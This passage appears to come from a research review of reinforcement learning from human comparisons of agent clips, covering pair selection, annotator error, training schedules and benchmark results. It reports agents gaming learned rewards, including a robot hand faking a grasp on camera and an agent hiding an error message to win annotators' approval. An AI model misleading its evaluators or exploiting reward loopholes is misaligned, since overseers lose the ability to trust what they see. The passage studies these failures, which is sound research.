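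The difficulty of judging similar clips matters more if the system keeps selecting them. Many systems, including that of Christiano's group, select the pairs for which several reward models' predictions differ most. Mu and colleagues show that this tends to select clips with similar returns. Suppose the models' estimates of the difference between two clips vary by 1 in either direction. If the true difference is 0, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip ranges widely, from 0.27 to 0.73. If the true difference is 5, it ranges only from 0.98 to 0.998. So the pairs that seem most informative are often the ones people find hardest to judge. This may help explain why Ibarz and colleagues found that selecting pairs this way did no better than selecting them at random.

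*S-EPOA* first has the agent practise a range of distinct behaviours without any reward. It then favours pairs of clips that come from different behaviours with different estimated returns, while still giving weight to disagreement. The researchers tested this with a program that answers at random whenever the full trajectories behind two clips have similar returns. At one setting, the returns differed enough to avoid a random answer in 24–36% of the pairs chosen by disagreement and 29–48% of those chosen by S-EPOA, depending on the task. People also found S-EPOA's pairs easier to distinguish. But the method still learned faster than its competitors in a test with error-free answers, so avoiding mistakes can't be the only reason it works.

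How much damage wrong answers do depends heavily on the learning method. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to press a button, using a program set to give some wrong answers. An existing method succeeded 16% of the time when 10% of answers were wrong, and 2% of the time when 15% were wrong. Adding the learned reward to a simple hand-written one, based on distances between the hand, the object and the goal, raised success to 99% and 46% respectively. The method in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* lost performance only gradually on four-legged robots as the share of reversed answers rose to 20%.

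Random errors partly cancel out over many comparisons, but a consistent bias doesn't. If people regularly misjudge speed because one robot takes longer strides, collecting more answers reinforces the error.

### Clips from different stages of a task

Many tasks have stages. To open a window, a robot arm has to reach the handle and then pull it. A person may have to compare a clip of the arm approaching the handle with one of it pulling the handle, and it isn't clear what a good answer would be. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, showed people 20-step clips from an expert policy for this task and asked which was more useful for achieving the goal. People clearly preferred clips from later in the task.

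This preference is reasonable, since the arm pulling the window open is closer to success, and a reward for progress would rank the clips the same way. But the regret model doesn't easily explain it. All the clips came from an expert, so the decisions in them should have been about equally good and their regrets close to 0. People still had a preference, and it seems to have been based on how far the task had progressed. The wording of the question probably encouraged this, because people were asked about usefulness for the goal, not how well the arm moved.

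Even a sensible answer may teach the agent little. Luan and colleagues analyse a simplified task in which the agent passes through a fixed chain of stages and chooses one action in each. To act well, it only needs to know which action is best in each stage. If people's preferences between stages always outweigh their preferences between actions, comparing clips from different stages shows which stage they prefer, but the agent passes through both anyway. In a task with 100 stages, about one random pair in a hundred comes from the same stage. In the worst case, the number of extra comparisons needed grows with the square of the number of stages.

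*STAIR* therefore prefers pairs from the same stage. It has no list of stages, so it estimates how hard it is for the current policy to get from one state to another and groups states that are easy to reach from each other. The researchers tested it on opening a door, using a program instead of people to compare clips according to the benchmark reward. With 2,000 comparisons, *STAIR* succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 29% for PEBBLE, a widely used method that selects pairs by disagreement. The program made no mistakes, which suggests that mixed-stage pairs are a problem at least partly because they provide less useful information, not just because they confuse people. *STAIR* also did better than PEBBLE on walking and running tasks, which have no obvious stages, so its advantage may not come only from matching stages.

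The chain model assumes that the agent always moves on to the next stage, but a real robot arm can stay at the handle. If people only compared approaches with approaches and pulls with pulls, their answers wouldn't show that pulling is worth more than hovering beside the handle. Some comparisons across stages are therefore necessary, even if the agent learns little from most of them.

### What the annotator cannot see

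A clip can also leave out what the annotator needs to see. In its 2017 account of the backflip experiments, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, the hand learned to place itself in front of the object, as seen from the camera, which looked like a grasp. The annotators' answers were reasonable given what they saw, but they were wrong about what had happened because a real grasp and a fake one looked the same on screen. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

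More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped. Annotators who can't see depth will approve of the fake grasp every time, and the reward model will predict their approval accurately. It will also score well on held-out comparisons, because the people who made those judged from the same camera view.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this problem with an annotator who sees only part of what happens, forms a belief about the rest, and compares the clips by their average return under that belief. In one of their examples, an agent tries to install software by typing commands. Both of its attempts run into an error, but in one of them the agent hides the error message. The annotator sees no error, assumes that all went well, and prefers that attempt.

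An agent trained on such answers maximises how good its behaviour appears. For any behaviour, this apparent return can be broken down as

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

where the last two terms are the average amounts by which the annotator thinks too well or too badly of what happened. Suppose training finds the behaviour with the highest apparent return, and its true return is lower than the best possible. Compared with the truly best behaviour, it must then have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for gaining approval by increasing overestimation, as the robot hand did. Overjustification means sacrificing real performance to reduce underestimation. For example, if quiet work is worth 10 but looks like 7, and work with constant demonstrations of progress is worth 9 and looks like 9, training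 will favour the demonstrations.

Neither problem requires the agent to intend anything, because the optimisation favours whatever produces better answers. Christiano's group reduced the risk in their experiments by choosing tasks in which the screen showed nearly everything relevant, but that isn't possible for a long piece of software or a robot working inside a cupboard.

The learner can sometimes correct for the missing information if it is given what the annotator could see and what the annotator would have assumed about the rest. Lang and colleagues show that in some environments the answers then determine the true return up to a constant, while in others several returns still fit, however many answers there are. The correction also needs an accurate model of people's beliefs. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suggest using the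 internal representations of large AI models to approximate what an evaluator believes, but this proposal is still preliminary. Adding a second camera is a much safer remedy when it is possible.

### Answers without a preference behind them

Partial return, regret and the theory of hidden information all assume that the annotator has a preference, even if it is noisy or based on a false belief. Work that treats annotation as a kind of survey challenges this assumption. On this view, an answer is a measurement that depends on the question and the interface, and there may be no stable preference behind it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites D'Alonzo and co-workers (2026) for the idea that modelling preferences is an act of survey design. It also cites studies in which annotators changed their answers because they believed a learning system would use them, sometimes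 overriding their own judgement to teach the system a norm.

In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave different answers to the same policy question at different times, in a pattern that looked almost random. He called these answers, which had no opinion behind them, non-attitudes. People comparing clips can easily give such answers too, especially when the interface requires a choice. In their experiment with people, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues had five volunteers make 400 comparisons of a robot arm opening a window and asked them to avoid ties. Some pairs presumably looked equally good or equally bad to the volunteers, but the data record one clip as better in every pair.

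That experiment also showed volunteers each clip's total reward, as a "soft reference", because people don't judge by return alone. In the delivery study, displaying such a number shifted people's answers towards it. A volunteer with no preference could easily have picked the clip with the higher number. Such answers would agree with the benchmark without reflecting any independent human judgement.

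Asking the same person about the same pair again later, with the clips' positions swapped, would reveal some choices made without a real preference, since someone who prefers one clip should usually choose it again. But an undecided person may also answer consistently by following a habit, such as choosing the clip with more movement. Random answers would push the two clips' scores towards equality, which does little damage if nobody cares about the difference. A habit of choosing movement trains the reward model to score movement highly, and the agent will then produce as much of it as it can.

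## Training agents on the learned reward: procedure and results

An agent that maximises a learned reward changes its behaviour as it improves, and the new behaviour may not resemble any of the clips people have already compared. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept collecting comparisons throughout training. Acting, comparing clips and refitting the reward model ran in parallel without waiting for each other, so the agent may have been training on a slightly outdated reward.

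### Acting, comparing and refitting

The first clips came from an untrained agent that acted more or less at random. Comparisons of these clips made up a quarter of the total on the robot tasks and the first 500 on Atari. On Atari, Christiano's group also trained the reward model on these comparisons before the agent began to learn, because an agent that starts by maximising the output of an untrained reward model might learn a bad policy and never unlearn it.

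From then on, the rate of comparisons falls in proportion to

c / (T + c)

where T is the number of steps so far and c is 2 million for the robots and 5 million for Atari. On the robot tasks, the rate has halved after 2 million steps and halved again after 6 million. Ibarz and colleagues used the Atari version, with 500 comparisons before training and 6,300 spread over 50 million steps. On that schedule, about half of the 6,300 fall in the first quarter of the run. The agent needs a decent reward model early on, but some comparisons have to be left for the situations it reaches later. On Atari, the 2017 system also refitted the reward model only to the latest 3,000 answers, so that new ones carried enough weight.

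Each refit changes the reward, which makes it harder to train the agent. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly make small changes to the policy to increase the current reward, because these methods had worked with changing rewards before. The only setting they adjusted was the bonus for acting unpredictably, since an agent that has stopped exploring can't respond when the reward changes. Ibarz and colleagues instead used DQN, which estimates the value of each action and learns repeatedly from stored experience. Their system recalculated the reward for each stored step whenever it reused that step, so the agent always learned from the latest reward.

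Using human annotators also slows the feedback loop. In the 2018 experiments, training ran in rounds of 100,000 steps. A synthetic annotator labelled clips after every round, but human annotators did so only about every six hours, or once every twelve rounds. The agent could therefore pursue a mistaken reward for more than a million steps before anyone corrected it.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

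Annotators see only a tiny share of what the agent does, so it should matter which clips they see. Christiano's group drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, had each of the three networks in the reward model predict the annotator's answers, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Suppose the networks give the first clip of pair A a 90%, 80% and 20% chance of winning, and the first clip of pair B 55%, 50% and 45%. The variance is 0.096 for pair A and 0.002 for pair B, so the annotator gets pair A, where either answer will show that at least one network was badly wrong.

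Disagreement is a crude guide, though. It favours near-ties and misses any mistake that all three networks share, because the variance is then low. On some tasks in the 2017 tests, agents did worse when disagreement guided the choice of clips than when the choice was random. Ibarz and colleagues used random choice instead. In principle, the best question is the one whose answer should improve the agent most, but that is much harder to calculate.

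A better rule for choosing pairs may still be worth having. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on ten tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. They used several reward models to predict the probability that the first clip in each candidate pair would win, then scored the pair by adding the mean of the predictions to their standard deviation. A pair for which every model predicts 95% scores 0.95, while a pair with predictions of 30%, 50% and 70% scores about 0.7. Unlike the 2017 rule, this one therefore often picks pairs whose answer already looks clear. The researchers wanted to favour clips with high predicted reward, but the score reflects only how far the first clip is ahead of the second.

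With this rule, average success over the ten tasks was 76%, compared with 69% without it. Another common rule, which picks the pairs whose outcome seems closest to an even split, averaged only 0.1% success at opening a door. People would probably find clear pairs easier to judge than near-ties. The experiment didn't test this, because a program with access to the true reward answered all the comparisons.

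### Why comparisons have to continue during training

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The resulting reward models captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part could lead to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

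An untrained Pong agent misses nearly every ball, so the early clips presumably showed many lost points and hardly any won ones. Annotators could show that missing the ball is bad, but they had few chances to show that getting it past the opponent is good. If they had seen the endless rallies that came later in training, they could have preferred clips with a winning shot.

A frozen reward model can be unreliable even when it has learned from comparisons from every stage of training. Ibarz and colleagues took the final reward model from their most successful run on each of nine Atari games, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a fixed reward model might be easier to learn from than a changing one. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. As training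 went on, the reward model's output rose sharply while the actual game score plummeted.

The new agents had found loopholes that the original agents had not exploited for long, if at all. Badly timed rewards are one source of loopholes. Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned rewards usually matched the game's rewards well over 1,000-step stretches but less well over 25-step ones, and in some games the agent could exploit the bad timing. For example, if the reward model gives points just before the agent picks up a key, the agent may earn the most reward by repeatedly approaching the key without taking it.

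This kind of exploitation didn't last when people or programs kept answering comparisons during training. Game scores sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when the answers contained errors, but the drops were temporary. Once the agent exploits a loophole often enough for it to appear in the clips, annotators can prefer other clips. This works only if they can see the problem, and they couldn't when the robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.

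Sometimes new clips aren't available, for instance because a half-trained robot would be dangerous to run. The agent then needs some other protection against errors in the learned scores. *PAWS* agents only imitate recorded clips, giving each one a weight of

w = exp(A / λ)

where A is the clip's learned score and λ sets how strongly training favours high-scoring clips. To choose λ, the researchers looked at the effective number of clips:

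n = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Four clips with equal weights give n = 4, and if one clip has nearly all the weight, n is close to 1. In a test on three tasks with 500 comparisons, success was highest when n was 10% of the clips. With 50 comparisons, a much larger share worked better because 10% left too little data to fit a policy. Fitting the policy to recorded clips keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour, but also limits how far it can improve on that behaviour.

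### The 2017 results

Christiano and colleagues judged success by hidden benchmark rewards and by watching the agents. Benchmark scores are more objective, but they exist only for tasks that already have a reward function and so can be trained without the method. To keep the benchmark tests fair, they removed early episode endings, which would have revealed information about the goal.

The researchers trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks using 700 human comparisons, 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic comparisons, or the true reward. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward on every task, although training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier for agents to follow because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually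 comes before a high reward.

Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human comparisons worked significantly better. This was at least partly because the instructions told people to prefer robots that were standing upright, which was a useful intermediate goal. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

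These comparisons between people and programs are rough. The synthetic results are averages of five runs, but each human result is a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for Reacher and Cheetah. Progress on Hopper was irregular because one contractor didn't keep to the labelling schedule.

The seven Atari games were harder. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on only 3,300 synthetic comparisons matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on synthetic comparisons got near that level but learned more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot without reaching it. On most games, agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons did about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. Their results were often similar to those from 40% fewer synthetic comparisons. On Qbert,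 the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level.

In the driving game Enduro, however, the agent trained on human comparisons beat the one trained on the true reward. The agent has to overtake other cars and rarely managed this by trying random actions, so it could learn little from either the true reward or the synthetic annotator. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. But the result also partly reflects a weak learning algorithm, which can produce a poor score even when the reward is good. With DQN and 6,800 synthetic comparisons, Ibarz and colleagues reached about 1,600 points in Enduro, while the 2017 algorithm scored 0 with 5,500 comparisons. The older algorithm did better on BeamRider, with 10,000 points to DQN's 3,000.

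For goals without a benchmark reward, Christiano's group answered the comparisons themselves:

- Hopper learned to repeat its backflip, landing upright each time, from the 900 comparisons.
- Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, in under an hour.
- An Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons. It managed this for a substantial part of each episode but got confused when the background changed.

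The evidence for these behaviours is a set of videos and the researchers' own descriptions. This is fairly convincing for a backflip, since anyone can see whether the robot turned over and landed. It would be less convincing for a goal that viewers might disagree about.

The benchmark runs that used human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of annotators' time. In an Atari run with 5,500 comparisons, annotators see at most 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or 0.55%. Christiano and colleagues estimated that their method needs roughly 1,000 times less human feedback than scoring every step. Labour already cost about as much as computing, so they argued that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns. That argument holds for minimum-wage contractors who need a few seconds per answer, but labour would cost far more than computing if the annotators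 were surgeons or had to read long documents.

### What synthetic annotators leave out

Most experiments use synthetic annotators because they answer immediately and cost almost nothing. Ibarz and colleagues used one to test how much performance agents lose when comparisons replace the true reward. They gave agents recorded games by an expert player, 6,800 synthetic comparisons, and another 1,000 pairs automatically labelled in favour of the expert's clip. The table compares these agents' average scores with those of agents that had the same recordings and the true reward.

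| Game | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward led to better results on two games and worse results on seven, with Seaquest worse by a wide margin. In that game a submarine has to surface for air, which the agent never learned to do. Because the researchers had removed episode endings, running out of air brought only a small penalty, and the agent more than made up for it by shooting enemies in the time it saved by not surfacing. Removing the endings prevented an information leak but also changed the task.

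With human annotators and the same recordings, but without the automatic pairs, performance was similar on most games, better on BeamRider, and clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Part of the reason for the worse results was that people chose the wrong clip, judged by the game's score, in 5–10% of comparisons. When the researchers added errors at this rate to synthetic answers, performance hardly fell on most games, but it did fall on Montezuma's Revenge.

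People also pursued goals of their own, which random errors don't reproduce. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the player died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Dropping the ball was then sometimes worthwhile for the agent, because the restart offered an easy hit. People also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. They may have meant to encourage exploration, but the resulting rewards trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

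Not all of this is human failure. An annotator who dislikes seeing the player die has a reasonable preference that the game's score doesn't reflect. But the answers about hitting the ball led to behaviour that the annotators presumably didn't want either. A synthetic annotator avoids both cases because it is built to have the same goal that the researchers use to grade the agent.

Synthetic annotators also avoid two problems that arise with people. Contractors disagree with one another, and they work uneven hours, so their answers can be concentrated on whatever the agent was doing at the time. Christiano and colleagues suspected that both problems worsened the Atari results of agents trained on human feedback.

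Every synthetic annotator has a preference model built in. The one in the *PAWS* experiments prefers the clip whose actions an expert policy would have been more likely to take, rather than the clip with the higher total reward. This is close to judging by regret, and *PAWS* assumes that people judge this way. Assmus and colleagues likewise simulated answers that follow the assumptions of their own method, SP3O. Good results in such tests show that a method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for people.

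### Results from 2026

In a small test for *PAWS*, ten volunteers who were not among the researchers each compared 50 pairs of clips for two Meta-World tasks. They could not declare a tie. Each training run used one person's answers, and the table gives the average success rates over the ten runs.

| Method | Pressing a button | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation without learned scores | 44.7% | 73.6% |
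| Contrastive preference learning | 47.5% | 55.6% |
| *Preference Transformer* | 55.2% | 76.9% |
| *PAWS*, simple network | 56.2% | 86.0% |
| *PAWS*, transformer | 57.2% | 82.2% |

On the button task, the differences between the last three rows are well within the margin of error. On the door task, the simple version's lead over the other methods is probably real. With 50 synthetic comparisons, the simple version scored 82% on the button and 65% on the door, but with human comparisons it did better on the door. Imitation's scores, previously 69% on the button and 48% on the door, shifted in the same direction, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from using human annotators.

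Across ten tasks, *PAWS* averaged 51–52% with 50 synthetic comparisons, slightly above the 46% for imitation. With 500 comparisons, it averaged 78%, compared with 57% for imitation.

Nabail and colleagues gave their agents a harder problem, with no recorded behaviour to start from. Each agent learns a model of how its environment responds to actions and uses it to plan ahead. To encourage exploration, the planner adds a bonus for actions whose consequences or rewards are still uncertain. Once the comparisons run out, the agent stops planning and follows the policy it has learned. The table shows results for five of the ten tasks and the average for all ten. The second method is the same planner without the bonus or the special choice of pairs, and RUNE is an earlier method that explores where its reward models disagree.

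| Task | Synthetic comparisons | UBP2 | Planner without bonus | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a window | 500 | 93% | 75% | 85% |
| Pressing a coffee-machine button | 1,000 | 86% | 75% | 90% |
| Opening a drawer | 5,000 | 78% | 44% | 36% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 5,000 | 36% | 1% | 36% |
| Hammering a nail | 10,000 | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 500–10,000 | 76% | 63% | 61% |

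These figures average success over all of training, so they favour fast learning and understate the agents' final performance. The *PAWS* figures are each run's best level, which makes the two sets hard to compare. Even so, *PAWS* needed far fewer comparisons, reaching 74% on the sweeping task with 500. But a quarter of its recorded clips came from a policy that already succeeded 97% of the time, so the answers only had to help pick out good behaviour that was in the data, while the UBP2 agents had to discover it.

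Wang and colleagues designed their method, PrefO2O, to avoid the need for human comparisons on the new task. It starts from 100 human comparisons on each of a few related tasks. A network turns each pair of clips into a short list of numbers describing how the two clips differ, and training makes these lists similar across tasks. As the robot practises the new task, the method matches new pairs with similar old ones and copies their labels, giving less weight to doubtful matches. In one case it matched a pair from a sweeping task with a pair from a window-closing task because in both pairs, one robot approached its target more efficiently than the other.

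In simulation, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained with synthetic comparisons on the new task, and sometimes better. When the old comparisons came from a different robot, success rates fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. The researchers also ran the policies on a real robot arm, which stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. With PEARL, an earlier transfer method, the arm succeeded in 2 of 10 and 1 of 10. Ten attempts per task give only a rough success rate, but the combined difference between 13 successes in 20 attempts and 3 in 20 is unlikely to be due to chance.

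Transfer works when people care about the same things in the old and new tasks, such as a direct approach and a firm grip. Wang and colleagues say it is still an open problem when the new task depends on something absent from all the old tasks. The reward model keeps changing during training, but only in response to copied labels, so if the agent found a loophole, no human would be there to rate that behaviour lower.

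### Training without a reward model

Contrastive preference learning, which goes straight from comparisons to a policy, relies on a mathematical link between a policy and its advantages. For an expert that also keeps some randomness in its behaviour, the logarithm of an action's probability is, up to scale, the action's advantage. The policy's own probabilities can therefore take the place of the scores in the preference model:

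P = 1 / (1 + exp(α(ℓ² − ℓ¹)))

Here ℓ¹ and ℓ² are the sums of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in the two clips, and α is a scaling factor. Suppose α is 1, and the policy gives the two actions in the first clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the second 0.25 and 0.2. The products are 0.2 and 0.05, so the formula predicts that the annotator will prefer the first clip 80% of the time. Training on the annotator's answers produces a policy directly, by making the actions in preferred clips more likely relative to those in rejected ones.

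SP3O, a method from Assmus and colleagues, collects new clips as the agent learns. It inverts the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how much better one clip is than the other from the share of answers favouring each. The policy then shifts towards the actions in the better clip, by an amount that depends on this estimate. On three simulated robots, at least one version of SP3O beat the other methods without a reward model when episodes were longest. The researchers didn't compare SP3O with methods that use a reward model.

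Training without a reward model is simpler because there is no second network to store, tune and update. It also removes the risk that the model's rewards will be inaccurate for behaviour it was never trained on, and the risk that the agent will exploit a frozen model. The agent can still learn to produce clips that mislead the annotator.

The main drawback is that SP3O gets less training out of each answer. In the 2017 experiments, a few thousand comparisons were enough to provide a reward for each of 50 million steps. SP3O needs new answers after every batch of trajectories, and in the robot tests the program judged each pair 50 times. With 1,000-step episodes and 50-step clips, each update uses 900 pairs, so 100 updates require 4.5 million answers. A person taking four seconds per answer would need 5,000 hours. Assmus and colleagues accept that their method suits only settings where feedback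 is easy to get, such as those with AI annotators.

Contrastive preference learning can work from a fixed set of comparisons, but in the *PAWS* tests it needed a fairly large set to beat imitation. With 500 synthetic comparisons it succeeded 68% of the time, ahead of imitation but behind *Preference Transformer*. With 50 it succeeded 43% of the time, less often than imitation. The tests come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and they used data that suited that method, so the exact gaps may not carry over to other data.

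There is also no reward model to pass on to the next task. PrefO2O does pass one on, and its agents learned more slowly at first when the researchers left out this step. Assmus and colleagues suggest that SP3O could need fewer human answers if a network learned to predict them, but they add that such a network might have much the same problems as a reward model.
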